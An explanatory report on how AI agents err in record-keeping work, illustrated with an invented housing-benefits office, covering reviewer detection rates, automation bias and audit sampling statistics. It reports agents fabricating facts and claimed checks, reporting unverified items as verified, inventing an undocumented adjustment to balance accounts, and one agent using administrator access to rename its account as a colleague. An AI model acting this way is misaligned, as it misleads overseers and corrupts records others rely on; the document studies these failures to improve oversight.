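Agents also reuse conclusions from their earlier notes. Suppose the housing agent records in March that it has checked a tenant's income of £1,400. If it relies on that note in April, when her new payslip shows £1,900, it will overpay her by £150 even though the correct income is in the file.

Agents often hand part of a job to a second agent, or sub-agent, which may inherit everything the first one has written. Hu and Ramachandran (2026) tested this situation in *The Delegation Danger Band*. They gave small models tasks that could be solved from the evidence alone, such as adding up amounts. Sometimes they added only a correct note, and sometimes they also added up to 32 copies of an outdated conclusion.

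Qwen3-1.7B, one of the smaller models, got 66% of the tasks right from the evidence alone. With the correct note and 32 outdated copies, it got about 47% right. Neutral text of the same length did not cause a similar drop, so the content of the old notes was responsible. Larger versions of Qwen3 ignored the outdated copies and did better than without any notes.

But that protection depended on the correct note. When Hu and Ramachandran removed it and left only the evidence and the outdated conclusion, even the 8-billion-parameter version followed the outdated conclusion 94% of the time. The housing agent would be in this position in April, with a new payslip and an old note, but no note saying that the income had changed.

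These percentages don't carry over to an office, because the models are far smaller than those an office would probably use in 2026 and 32 copies of one note is an artificially high number. The remedy of passing on only the current conclusion is more likely to carry over. With it, the models got 94.8% right on average, compared with 73.7% when the researchers passed on everything. But the researchers knew which notes were out of date, and an office would need its own way to tell. It could attach the payslip's date to each note and have the harness withdraw the note when a newer payslip arrives.

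### Where a long run first goes wrong

An old note is one example of an early mistake that shows up much later. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, traced such mistakes through the full logs of 95 failed runs, mostly by teams of agents answering research questions. The median first error came 18% of the way through a run, which would be around step 9 of 50, and the visible failure came much later. A reviewer who reads only the last few steps would usually see only the result of the mistake.

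In 40 runs, the original error was a bad decision by an agent that had the information it needed. In 10, an agent misread or overlooked something it had been shown. Another 10 went wrong at the start because a managing agent garbled the task or gave its team a different one. A similar error at the housing office would be to ask for a tenant's annual income and store the answer in the monthly field, which would make the payment wrong even if every later step were correct.

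In 68 of the 95 runs, the log contained evidence against the error before the run failed, but agents acted on it in only seven. In one case, an agent assigned to verify a list of gyms noted that the distances to them were "simulated" but still reported the gyms as verified. Someone or something raised a warning in 29 runs, but the response never fully removed the wrong information, usually because the agents changed their next step but kept the belief that had caused the problem.

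These figures understate how well agents correct themselves. Wang and colleagues studied only failed runs, and a run in which an agent fixed its own error would often have succeeded and been left out. They also used Claude to classify the errors, without checking whether human readers agreed with it on the same questions. In 59% of the runs where they could compare the two, the starting point Claude chose was within one step of the decisive mistake that people had marked. The labels for types of error are probably less certain than the broad finding that failures started early.

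### Entries with nothing behind them

Fabrication was the original error in 25 of the 95 runs. An agent stated a fact it hadn't looked up, claimed a check it hadn't made, or gave a tool a placeholder such as an invented file path. Sometimes the tool then reported success, so the log contained a genuine success message for work that had no real input.

An agent that keeps accounts may be tempted to make up an entry because the totals have to agree. Suppose the invented office paid a tenant £600, but a late correction changed the amount in her case record to £450. At the end of the month, the bank total is £150 higher than the total of the case records. The agent should trace the difference to the tenant and record an overpayment. If its instructions are to make the totals agree, it could instead add a £150 "adjustment" with no document behind it. The totals would then match, but the office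 would have lost its only sign of the overpayment.

The overall AccountingBench figures show that a good first month is weak evidence that later balances are based on real transactions, but they don't show how much of the error came from entries like this. An agent's summary can also disagree with its own entries, which is easier to find because recalculation exposes it.

Wang and colleagues judged that a rule against storing unsourced claims would have been the most direct safeguard in 20 of the runs they studied, mainly those involving fabrication. They did not rerun the agents with such a rule. At the housing office, the harness could refuse any adjustment that doesn't cite a bank transaction or a case record, though someone would still have to check some of the citations.

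### False submissions and lasting damage

A false record can also come from the harness. Wang and colleagues kept finding final answers that no agent had written when they read runs by Magentic-One, a team of agents built to search the web and handle files. The model provider's content filter had blocked a request and crashed the coordinating agent, but the harness had printed an answer anyway. A text search, which didn't depend on Claude's judgement, found the crash in 26 of 58 Magentic-One runs, and 25 of those 26 ended with one of these answers. If a housing harness did the same after a crash, it could submit a payment figure that no agent had calculated, and an officer would have no reason to suspect it.

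Agents also create false records in systems other people use. In a simulated software company, an agent had to ask a colleague named Alex Turner where some files were. It was logged in to the company chat as an administrator, and it renamed its own account "Alex Turner". It then sent the question to a different colleague and reported for 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. The run ended after 22 minutes without the agent restoring the account's name, so anyone who later looked up Alex Turner could have found the wrong account.

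Restarting the agent from an earlier point would not have fixed that account, because the change was in the chat system. Even when nothing outside the agent has changed, a restart often doesn't help. Wang and colleagues judged that a restart would have been enough in 35 of their 95 runs. In 56, the fault was in the plan, the instructions or the rule for when to stop, so the agent would probably have made the same mistake again.

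Almost none of those runs changed anything outside the agents' own workspace, so they offer little evidence about repairing real systems. A benefits office pays tenants every month. If the agent records a tenant's income as £1,040 instead of £1,400, an officer can correct the figure in seconds, but the office has already paid the tenant an extra £108 and must either ask for it back or write it off.

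## What human reviewers catch and miss

An officer who checks a record before the money goes out can stop an overpayment like that one. If comparing a record with its payslip and tenancy agreement takes six minutes, the invented housing office would need 2,000 hours a month to check all 20,000 records. At about 150 working hours per person, that would take 13 full-time staff doing nothing else. An office that introduced an agent to save staff time is unlikely to hire them.

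Even 13 officers would not find every error. The detection rate is the share of the errors in front of a checker that the checker finds, and it determines how many errors remain after a review:

errors left = N × p × (1 − c × d)

N is the number of records, p is the share that are wrong, c is the share that the officers check, and d is the share of errors they find in the records they check. At the invented office, 200 records are wrong (N × p = 200). In laboratory experiments, people find about 63% of the errors that researchers plant in spreadsheets. If the officers check every record and find errors at the same rate, they find 126 errors and leave 74. If they check a random half, they leave 137.

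The formula assumes that officers correct every error they find and don't introduce new ones. It also leaves out false alarms. If officers wrongly query 1% of the 19,800 correct records, they raise 198 queries, more than the number of real errors they find.

### Experiments with planted errors

Panko (1999), in *Applying Code Inspection to Spreadsheet Testing*, gave 60 undergraduates a spreadsheet with eight planted errors and tried to keep them from rushing. Working alone, they found 63% of the errors. They then met in groups of three to inspect the spreadsheet again, and the groups found 83%. The groups only pooled errors their members had already found, and one group left out an error that a member had found alone.

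If three inspectors worked independently and each had a 63% chance of finding any given error, at least one of them would find it 95% of the time (1 − 0.37³). The groups found fewer errors than that, probably because some errors were hard for everyone to find. Extra officers at the housing office would therefore help less than they would if their chances of missing an error were independent, and checking every record three times would take at least 6,000 hours a month.

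| Detection rate | Errors left if officers check every record | Errors left if they check a random half |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 120 | 160 |
| 63% (one student in Panko's experiment) | 74 | 137 |
| 83% (a group of three) | 34 | 117 |
| 95% (three independent inspectors) | 10 | 105 |

Other experiments found similar rates. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Static Analysis Programs Versus Manual Inspection* (Aurigemma and Panko, 2014) cites eight experiments in which 982 participants found 63% of the planted errors. Panko's 2016 review gives an average of 60% for nine experiments, which probably include most of the same eight. Errors that people make naturally seem no easier to find. In *The Detection of Human Spreadsheet Errors by Humans versus Inspection (Auditing) Software* (2010), inspectors found 54 of 97 such errors, or 56%.

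Panko describes a 1993 experiment in which experienced spreadsheet users did no better at finding errors than inexperienced ones, though certified accountants found slightly more errors than business students. In *Spreadsheet Presentation and Error Detection* (1996), Galletta, Hartzel and colleagues gave 113 business students a one-page spreadsheet containing eight errors, and the students found about half. Those who could see the formulas, and so could trace a mistake, did no better than those who saw only the numbers. Students who worked on paper found more errors than those who worked on a screen, but they took longer.

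None of these people were checking benefit records, so the detection rate at a housing office could be well above or below 63%. A housing officer has the payslip to compare with the record, which should make a misread income easier to spot than a faulty formula. But the students knew they were looking for mistakes and had several on one page, while the officer has to find one wrong record in a hundred.

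### Which errors get through

Some errors are much easier to notice than others. According to *Thinking is Bad* (2008), a review of research on human error, proofreaders catch about 85% to 95% of misspellings that don't form a word, such as "ther" for "there". They catch only about 70% of those that form another word, such as "live" for "love". The swapped digits in the tenant's record are like the second kind, because £1,040 is an ordinary income.

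Spreadsheet inspectors show a similar pattern. In an earlier review, Panko reports that they find close to 90% of typing errors and wrong cell references in short formulas, but far fewer logic errors and omissions. In the 2010 study of natural errors, people found only 48% of the mistakes that came from faulty planning rather than faulty execution. At the housing office, counting a travel refund as wages is a mistake of this kind. Leaving a payslip unopened is an omission, and an officer would see no sign of it in the case record.

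A single detection rate doesn't show these differences. Suppose 100 of the office's 200 errors are typing errors, of which officers find 90%, and the other 100 are omissions and wrong categories, of which they find 36%. Officers still find 63% overall and miss 74 errors, but 64 of the missed errors are omissions and wrong categories. A second review of the same kind would miss most of those 64 again.

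### Trusting a reasonable process

Reviewers see the agent's answer when they check its work, which can bias their judgment. Automation bias is the tendency to accept what an automated system proposes even when it is wrong. In anchoring, a related problem, people are more likely to agree with an AI system's decision if they see it before forming their own. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue from earlier research, without a new experiment, that both make human oversight of agents less reliable.

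Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, tested how well people check the work of a web-browsing agent in three studies of 12 people each, all employees of a large technology firm.

In the first, people supervised the agent while it worked. One task was to calculate how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium, and 10 of the 12 completed attempts were wrong. In six attempts, the agent couldn't find the child's ticket price and estimated it. Only three of the users noticed, and none of them got the right answer. In another task, a user believed a log entry that the agent had put three items in a shopping cart, although the cart held only two.

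In the second study, people judged finished answers with the help of one of three summaries. They correctly judged 39% of the wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a cited text, and 65% with a checklist of requirements and assumptions. For right answers, the rates were 83% to 100%. People who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process had looked reasonable.

That gap is consistent with automation bias but doesn't prove it. Nobody judged the same answers believing a person had written them, so some of the errors may have been hard to find regardless. The three summaries also came with different tasks, which makes their ranking uncertain.

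For the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues built an interface that linked the checklist to highlighted evidence, and compared it with the agent's ordinary display. Twelve new participants each judged eight answers, half of them wrong. Accuracy was 72.9% with the ordinary display and 77.1% with the new one, a difference of two judgements out of 48. The averages in the published results imply that people caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each interface. The difference arose because they rejected two fewer right answers with the new one.

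When people caught an error, they took an average of 230 seconds with the new interface, compared with 271 with the ordinary display. But when they accepted a wrong answer, they were more confident with the new interface, averaging 4.8 on a seven-point scale compared with 3.6. These differences are rough because there were so few participants.

The checklist may have contributed to the false confidence. It showed a green tick whenever the agent claimed to have met a requirement, even if the claim was false. A housing office could easily build a similar review screen, with a tick next to "income matches payslip". Unless separate software has compared the two, the tick shows only that the agent claimed they match.

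### Checking without testing

People can also work hard at a review and still miss the error. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people completed six short programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks and visibly failed the automatic checks in another two. In the remaining two, it passed the checks but contained a silent defect, such as a broken requirement. The instructions warned everyone that the checks covered only basic functions.

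Participants fixed the silent defect in 28 of 71 cases, or 39%. In 34 of the other 43, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. Average confidence was almost as high for missed defects as for fixed ones. An office therefore can't rely on its officers' confidence to decide which records need a second look.

Carelessness doesn't explain most of the misses, since people went beyond the required check in 65 of the 71 cases. In 23 cases they did only generic checks, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its own code. In 35 cases they produced evidence that exposed the defect, but in five of those they looked at the evidence and didn't see the problem.

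A reviewer's choice of check can determine whether they find an error. In one task, an agent had to add up a member's charges, but its code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. A sensible-looking test with a cancelled charge would miss this, because the code gets that total right. A test with a charge and an equal refund would reveal it, because the total should be zero and the code returns the full charge. Similarly, an officer who only recalculates the tenant's payment would miss the swapped digits, because the arithmetic is correct.

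Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it, though some of the extra time must have gone into the repair itself. Beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects and advanced programmers fixed 57%, but these groups had only six and seven people. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. If the same holds at the housing office, officers who know the benefit rules well will be better reviewers than those who know the software well.

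The 39% also depends on which defects Dissanayake and colleagues planted. People fixed 75% of the defects in the easiest task and 8% in the hardest.

### When errors are rare

A housing officer who spends six minutes on each record will see a wrong one about every ten hours if 1% of records contain errors. Seeing so many correct records may make people less careful. One AI user whom Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed before their experiment said, "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless."

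In the experiment, this may have happened quickly. People fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came directly after a visible failure, but only one of 11 when one correct task came in between. Only six people were in the second situation, and Dissanayake and colleagues call the result suggestive. Overall, people were no better at fixing silent defects after a visible failure (40%) than before one (39%).

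If reviewers do catch a smaller share of errors when errors are rarer, improving the agent will help less than expected. Suppose a better model halves the office's error rate to 0.5%, or 100 wrong records. If officers check every record and still catch 63% of the errors, 37 will remain. If they catch only 40%, 60 will remain. That is fewer than the original 74, but the reduction is less than half of what was expected.

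### Tired reviewers

Approval fatigue is the loss of attention that comes from approving one request after another. A housing officer who spends six minutes on each record would review 75 in a seven-and-a-half-hour day, and approval fatigue would mean paying less attention to the 75th than to the first. *Thinking is Bad* reports that people inspecting software on their own find 40% to 60% of the errors, and fewer when the inspection is rushed or goes on too long. This evidence comes from human reviewers, but they were reading code rather than approving an agent's work.

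Experiments on approvals can compare ways of asking for approval, but they have been too short to show what happens after hours of it. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026), 80 volunteers each decided whether to approve 12 actions that an agent proposed. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), 113 people went through 18 agent actions in sessions that averaged about 11 minutes.

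Turan (2026) argues in *Oversight Has a Capacity* that sending more actions to a human reviewer can make a system less safe, but did not measure any human reviewers. The data are 125 actions that a coding agent might take, such as deleting files, and Turan personally labelled each one as safe, in need of approval or forbidden. The three "reviewers" in the study were AI models playing a cautious, a pragmatic and a compliance-minded person. Their agreement score was 0.52, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

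Turan then simulated fatigue with an assumed formula:

reliability = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, reviews so far − C))

In this simulation, a reviewer can do a set number of reviews before tiring. If that number is 25, the reviewer catches everything in the first 25 reviews, and then the catch rate falls by two percentage points with each further review, to a minimum of 20%. The share of dangerous actions that got through was 57% when the reviewer had to check every action, and 42% when the system sent only the riskiest 64% of actions for review.

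Turan acknowledges that the result follows from the assumption that reviewers tire in this way. For a housing officer who starts fresh each morning, the same curve would give an average detection rate of about 67% over 75 records, but only 20% for the last ten. Real officers might tire much sooner or hardly at all. Turan suggests a study to fit the curve to real people, and knows of no earlier one for approvals of agent actions.

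Mitchell and colleagues recommend that employers rotate reviewers and train them to recognise fatigue. Both measures cost little enough to try without knowing exactly how accuracy falls as reviewers tire. An office could check whether they help by comparing how many errors its reviewers catch early and late in a shift.

### Experience and feedback

Field evidence from accounting is more encouraging. In the study by Jung Ho Choi and Chloe Xie, the accounting software gave a confidence score with each suggestion. According to Murray, senior accountants tended to step in when the score dropped, while junior staff were more likely to accept suggestions the software had flagged as uncertain. MIT Sloan reports that accountants who used the software moved about 8.5% of their time from data entry to work such as quality assurance and talking to clients. An agent can therefore free some of the time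 needed to review its work.

Selective review of this kind depends on the confidence score being low when the entry is wrong. If the housing agent misreads £1,400 as £1,040 and reports high confidence, even an experienced officer has no reason to check the entry. Choi and Xie also found a version of automation bias in which accountants tended to follow the AI even when it suggested different categories for an uncertain transaction.

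The firms in the study had chosen to use AI, so they may already have differed from other firms. Choi and Xie acknowledge this problem in their trial registration, *Human + AI in Accounting* (2024), and plan an experiment that assigns AI to accountants at random. Their published gains concern speed and the level of detail in the accounts. These don't include the share of AI errors that accountants caught, so they can't provide a detection rate for the formula.

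Feedback may help too. Halfway through the programming experiment, Dissanayake and colleagues showed participants which of their first three solutions had failed. The share of silent defects that participants fixed then rose from 28% to 51%. In the second half, participants were better at recognising a defect when they saw it, but they didn't check more often and were as confident as before. Practice could explain some of the improvement.

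The housing office could give similar feedback by planting some wrong records among the real ones, telling officers afterwards which they had missed, and removing the planted records before the payment run. This would also give the office its own detection rate to use instead of 63%, provided the planted errors resemble the agent's real ones.

### Writing down an answer first

Another idea is to hide the agent's answer until the reviewer has reached their own. *Human-AI Collaboration in Accounting Judgment* (Huang, Xiao and Wang, 2026) proposes that accountants first record their estimate, the evidence for it and their confidence in it. The screen then shows the AI's answer with links to its sources. The accountant compares the two and signs a final conclusion that explains any disagreement.

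At the housing office, an officer would read the payslip and type in £1,400 before seeing the agent's £1,040. Software could then flag the mismatch, so the officer wouldn't have to notice it. But the officer would be repeating the agent's work, which would use up much of the time the agent saved. The method would also miss an error that both the officer and the agent make, such as copying an overtime figure from the wrong month.

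Huang and colleagues designed their procedure for harder questions, such as whether a company can stay in business, where no document contains the right answer. They warn that people may become attached to a first estimate that is wrong, and that a required check can turn into a formality. They haven't tested whether the procedure improves judgement, and their planned study wouldn't show this either, because every participant would record an estimate first, leaving no comparison group. The housing office could make the comparison itself by hiding the agent's figure from half of its officers, planting the same errors in both groups' records, and measuring how many errors each group finds and how long each takes.

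## Sampling: how many records to check and what the result shows

Checking all 20,000 records would take officers at the invented housing office 2,000 hours a month, so the office will probably check a sample. A random 5% sample has 1,000 records and takes 100 hours. Since 200 of the 20,000 records are wrong, the sample will contain about 10 of them, and officers who catch 63% of wrong records will find about six.

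That makes the sample a poor way to find errors, because about 194 wrong records will go uncorrected, but it is a much better way to estimate the error rate. If the officers found all 10 errors in the sample, the office could estimate that 1% of its records were wrong, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.5% to 1.8%, or roughly 100 to 370 records. The range is wide, but it rules out an error rate of 5%, which may be all a manager needs to decide whether to keep using the agent.

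Auditing standards treat sampling as a way to reach conclusions about a whole set of records. The FRC's *ISA (UK) 530* (2025), the UK audit regulator's version of the international standard, requires every item to have a chance of selection. The calculations below also need the selection to be random, so the office should pick the records after the agent has finished with them, using software the agent can't control. If the payslip for a selected record is missing and no other check can take its place, the FRC tells auditors to count the record as an error. Replacing it with a record that is easier to check would hide the cases that have no evidence.

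### How many clean records it takes

Suppose the office wants to show that fewer than 1% of its records are wrong, and hopes to find no errors in its sample. If a share p of all records is wrong, a random record is correct with probability 1 − p, and n random records are all correct with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The office wants a clean sample to be unlikely, with a probability of at most 5%, if the error rate is really 1%. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and solving for n gives:

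n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

For p = 1%, this is −2.996 / −0.01005 = 298.1, so the office needs to check 299 records. If all 299 are correct, it can say with 95% confidence that its error rate is below 1%.

For small p, the answer is close to 3/p. If a sample of n records contains no errors, the upper limit on the error rate is about 3/n. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommend this rule to surgeons who have not yet seen a particular complication. The PCAOB's *AS 2315*, the US audit regulator's standard on sampling, gives a similar example. An auditor who can tolerate a 5% rate of departures from a control and finds none in 60 items (the exact formula gives 59) may conclude that the risk of a higher rate is acceptably low.

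The sample size needed barely depends on how many records an office holds. An office with 2,000 records would need to check about 277 of them to rule out a 1% error rate, and one with two million would need 299. A rule such as "check 5%" therefore gives small offices too little evidence. An office with 2,000 records would check only 100, and finding no errors in them would rule out only error rates of about 3% or higher.

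Checks of AI output often use even smaller samples. *AutoAnalysis* (2026) describes a system in which agents extract figures from research papers for a combined statistical analysis. Its developers reviewed 30 papers at each stage and called this a "sanity check". A separate auditing agent checked the figures extracted from 30 papers and found no incorrect mean, standard deviation or sample size. Even if the agent missed no errors and the 30 papers were a random sample, up to 9.5% of all the papers could still contain an error.

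A clean sample is also hard to get. If 0.5% of the housing office's records were wrong, half the rate it wants to rule out, a sample of 299 would have a 78% chance of containing at least one error. To have a 95% chance of a clean sample, the office could have only about three wrong records among its 20,000. An office that expects some errors should plan a larger sample that allows for them. A sample of 473, for example, can contain one error and still rule out a rate of 1%.

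### Allowing for missed errors

These sample sizes assume that officers notice every error. If they find only a share d of the errors in front of them, a random record reveals an error with probability p × d, and the formula becomes:

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p × d)

With an error rate of 1% and a detection rate of 63%, the office needs to check 475 records. If it stops at 299 and finds no errors, it can rule out only error rates of about 1.6% or more, equivalent to at least 316 wrong records.

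| Error rate to rule out | Clean records needed if officers miss nothing | Clean records needed if officers find 63% of errors | Hours for the larger sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 94 | 9 |
| 1% | 299 | 475 | 48 |
| 0.5% | 598 | 950 | 95 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,754 | 475 |

The last row slightly overstates the number of records to check, because the formula does not adjust for the sample being a large part of the 20,000 records.

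The PCAOB counts the chance of overlooking an error in a document as part of "nonsampling risk", and notes that this risk remains even when every item is checked. Its standard also says, in wording that applies until 15 December 2026, that good planning and supervision can make the risk negligible. The housing office has little reason to assume that they will, since people miss over a third of planted errors in experiments. The office can measure d by planting errors of its own.

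Officers also raise false alarms, which push the estimate the other way. Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, show how to correct for both problems (this is a different Choi from the one behind the accounting study). If a is the share of correct records that officers wrongly query, then:

share queried = d × p + a × (1 − p)

p = (share queried − a) / (d − a)

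At the housing office, with d = 63% and a = 1%, officers would query 1.62% of the sample. Reporting this as the error rate would overstate the true rate of 1% by more than half. The second formula recovers the true rate, but the office has to estimate d and a from a limited number of test cases, and sampling more records can't remove the uncertainty in those estimates. It is simpler to have a second officer examine the queried records, about 16 in every 1,000 sampled. This removes most of the false alarms, so the office mainly has to correct for missed errors.

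### A few severe errors

Records can be acceptable on average and still include a few very serious errors. Suppose five of the 200 wrong records would each stop a tenant's payment altogether. Each has a 95% chance of falling outside a random sample of 1,000, so the sample misses all five about 77% of the time (0.95⁵). Because officers also overlook some errors, the chance that they find none of the five rises to 85%.

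Enlarging the sample would take a lot of work. The office would have to check about 9,000 records to have a 95% chance of including even one of the five, and every record to be sure of including all five. The PCAOB tells auditors to examine individually any items for which they can't justify relying on a sample. At the housing office, software could list every payment that has fallen to zero, and officers could check the whole list.

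### Sampling in groups

In stratified sampling, the office divides its records into groups, called strata, and takes a random sample from each. Suppose 2,000 records come from photographed payslips and 18,000 from digital ones. Officers check 500 of each and find 30 errors among the photographed payslips (6%) and two among the digital ones (0.4%). The office has to weight each rate by the size of its group:

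0.1 × 6% + 0.9 × 0.4% = 0.96%

If it simply divided 32 errors by 1,000 records, it would report 3.2%, more than three times too much.

The best way to divide a sample depends on its purpose. To find errors, officers should concentrate on the photographed payslips, which yielded 15 times as many. To estimate the overall error rate as precisely as possible, the office should make each group's share of the sample proportional to the group's size times √(p(1 − p)), where p is the group's error rate. The square root measures how much the group's records vary. This rule, called Neyman allocation, gives 295 photographed payslips and 705 digital ones. Compared with a plain random sample of 1,000, it reduces the typical error of the estimate from about 0.31 to 0.25 percentage points. The office would need a rough idea of both error rates beforehand, perhaps from a small pilot sample.

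A poorly divided sample can give a less accurate estimate than a plain random one. Choi and colleagues grouped GPT-5.5's answers to 8,000 multiple-choice questions by the model's stated confidence, then simulated thousands of audits. The model had answered 80.5% correctly. When 200 checked answers were split equally among the groups, the estimate of its accuracy was typically off by 4.56 percentage points. When each group's share of the sample matched its share of the answers, the error fell to 2.46 points. A plain random sample of 200 would have been off by about 2.8 points, so proportional splitting helped a little, while equal splitting made the estimate much worse. Most of the answers were in the high-confidence group, but an equal split checked no more answers from that group than from any other.

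This method works even when the confidence scores are inaccurate. Choi and colleagues used the scores only to form the groups, then estimated how often the model was right from a random sample within each group. A housing office could do the same with an overconfident agent, as long as it also samples the records the agent is sure about.

### Sampling pounds instead of records

In a random sample of records, a £50 payment is as likely to be selected as a £1,500 payment. Monetary unit sampling selects individual pounds instead, and officers check whichever payment contains each selected pound. The FRC recommends considering this method because it directs more effort to large items and can reduce the sample size.

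The office first sets a tolerable misstatement, the largest total error it is prepared to accept. Suppose this is £120,000, or 1% of the £12 million it pays out. For 95% confidence with no errors in the sample, it multiplies by the same factor of 3 as before:

n = £12,000,000 × 3 / £120,000 = 300 selections

The office makes one selection for every £40,000 it pays out. It lists its payments in order with a running total, picks a random starting point within the first £40,000, and selects every 40,000th pound from there. A £600 payment has a 1.5% chance of selection, and a £1,200 payment has a 3% chance.

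Suppose the sample includes the tenant who received £708 instead of £600. The £108 overpayment is 15.3% of her payment. Her payment represents £40,000 of the total, so the office adds 15.3% of £40,000, about £6,100, to its estimate of the money overpaid. The office must also allow for chance, which takes the upper limit above £120,000. A sample of 300 is therefore large enough only if it contains no errors, and an office that expects some should make more selections.

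Measuring errors in money also makes some of them look unimportant. Even 200 overpayments of £108 would fall well within the tolerable misstatement, though the office might later ask 200 tenants to repay money. Underpayments are harder to catch because a payment that is too small is less likely to be selected, and one wrongly reduced to zero can't be selected at all.

The method has the same problem with missing records. If the agent never processed a new tenant's application, none of the £12 million belongs to that tenant, so an officer can't find the missing payment by selecting pounds from that total. To check for missing records, the office needs a separate sample that starts from source documents, here the incoming applications and payslips, as the PCAOB advises for omitted items.

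### Many errors with one cause

An agent can repeat the same mistake wherever the same conditions arise, whereas a tired clerk's mistakes tend to be scattered. The agent might mistakenly read the year-to-date column on every payslip from one payroll company. If the office picks its records in batches, these clustered errors can make the sample much less informative.

Suppose the agent works in 100 runs of 200 records each, and every record in one run is wrong while all the others are correct. If the office checks every record in three randomly chosen runs, it checks 600 records but has only a 3% chance of including the bad run. If it checks 600 records chosen at random from all the runs, it has a more than 99% chance of including at least one error.

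Survey statisticians measure this loss with the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here m is the number of records checked in each run, and ρ (rho) measures how much more alike records in the same run are than records in general. It is 0 if being in the same run makes no difference and 1 if the records in each run are either all correct or all wrong. Dividing the sample size by the design effect gives the number of independent records that would be equally informative. In the example, ρ is 1 and m is 200, so the design effect is 200 and the 600 records are as informative as three independent ones. With 50 records from each of 20 runs and a ρ of 0.1, the design effect is 5.9, and the 1,000 records are as informative as about 170 independent ones.

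Clustering can also make errors easier to correct. If all 200 errors come from one payroll company's payslips, a random sample of 299 records will contain about three of them. An officer who recognises the pattern can then search for every payslip from that company and find the other 197. For errors made by people, the FRC similarly suggests identifying all items that share the feature and extending the check to them.

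An error normally still counts in the estimate after its cause is found. The FRC lets auditors treat an error as an anomaly only in extremely rare circumstances, after further work has made them highly certain that it doesn't affect the remaining records. Correcting the agent's instructions would not meet that test for records the agent wrote before the correction.

### When the model changes

A clean sample of September's records is evidence about that month's records. The office can reasonably expect similar results in October if the agent, its instructions and the documents stay the same, but a new model could have a very different error rate. The office should therefore note which model version wrote each record and treat each version's records as a separate group.

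If the model is updated late in the month, a random sample of the month's records will provide little evidence about the new version. For example, if the update comes after five-sixths of the records are finished, a sample of 299 will include only about 50 from the new version. Even if all 50 are correct, the office can rule out only error rates above about 6% for that version.

Continuous checking can adapt to such changes. *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing* (Gibbs, Tibshirani and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method that sends every decision below a confidence threshold to a human auditor and spot-checks a random share of the rest. Suppose the housing office wants no more than 10% of the agent's errors to go unchecked, and spot-checks 5% of the high-confidence records. Each error found in a spot check counts as 20, because about 19 others like it are likely to have been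 missed. This raises the threshold, so officers check more records. An error found below the threshold lowers it slightly. If an update causes the agent to make high-confidence errors, the spot checks will start to find them.

The method's guarantee holds even if the agent changes, but it is weak when there are few errors. The gap between the target and the actual share of unchecked errors is at most (1/η + 1/γ) / (number of errors), where γ is the spot-check rate and η controls how far the threshold moves each time. If γ is 5%, η is 0.01 and there are 200 errors a month, the gap is at most 60 percentage points after one month and five after a year. Gibbs and colleagues offer an alternative measure for cases with few errors. They also assume that the auditor corrects every error in a checked decision. If officers checked the decisions containing 90% of the errors but noticed only 63% of those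 errors, about 43% of all errors would go uncorrected.

### Stopping when the evidence is strong enough

Checking more records after finding an error in the first 299 weakens the test, because it gives the records a second chance to pass. Suppose an office accepts the month's records if the first 299 have no errors. If it finds one error, it checks more, up to 473 in total, and accepts the records if it finds no others. If the true error rate is 1%, the office will wrongly accept the records 7.6% of the time instead of 5%.

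Election officials can keep checking without losing control of that risk by using a risk-limiting audit, which compares paper ballots with the reported result until the evidence is strong enough or people have counted every ballot by hand. *Sublinear Risk-Limiting Audits from Direct Ballot Selection and Statistical Ballot Manifests* (2026) defines the risk limit as the maximum chance that the audit will fail to detect a wrong outcome. Officials choose this limit in advance. By contrast, auditing a fixed percentage of ballots generally doesn't control the risk at all, according to *Implementing Risk-Limiting Post-Election Audits in California* (2009).

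*Risk-Limiting Tallies* (2019) describes a version in which the voting system commits to its reading of each ballot before auditors compare a random sample of those readings with the paper ballots. The housing office could follow the same order by locking the agent's records before selecting any to check.

The closer the election, the more ballots auditors need to check. In *Bernoulli Ballot Polling*, Ottoboni, Bernhard and colleagues (2018) calculated that a 1% sample of ballots with a 5% risk limit would have had at least a 99% chance of confirming the 2016 US presidential result in 42 states, assuming the reported margins were correct. But *Auditing Australian Senate Ballots* (2016) estimates that a contest in Tasmania with a margin of about 0.02% of the ballots would require a sample of roughly 16,000 ballots, even if auditors found no errors. This is close to the result of the 3/p rule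 when the margin is used in place of the error rate.

*Risk-limiting Financial Audits via Weighted Sampling without Replacement* (Shekhar, Xu and colleagues, 2023) adapted the idea to company accounts, using a statistical test that works like a series of bets. In a simple version for the housing office, the office hopes that its true error rate is 0.2% and wants to rule out 1%. It starts with a score of 1, which it multiplies by 0.998/0.99 (about 1.008) for each correct record and by 0.002/0.01 (0.2) for each wrong one. It stops and accepts the month's records once the score reaches 20.

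If 1% of the records are wrong, the bet is fair, so the expected score doesn't change from one record to the next. The score in a fair bet has at most a one-in-20 chance of ever reaching 20 times its starting value, however often the office looks at it, so the risk of wrongly accepting the records is at most 5%.

If the office finds no errors, the sequential test's score reaches 20 after 373 records, while the fixed sample needs 299. Each error adds about 200 records to the sequential test. If the true error rate is 0.2%, the office will check about 620 records on average before it can stop. The fixed sample is smaller, but at that error rate it has a 45% chance of containing at least one error, which would leave the office without an answer, whereas the sequential test lets it keep checking records.

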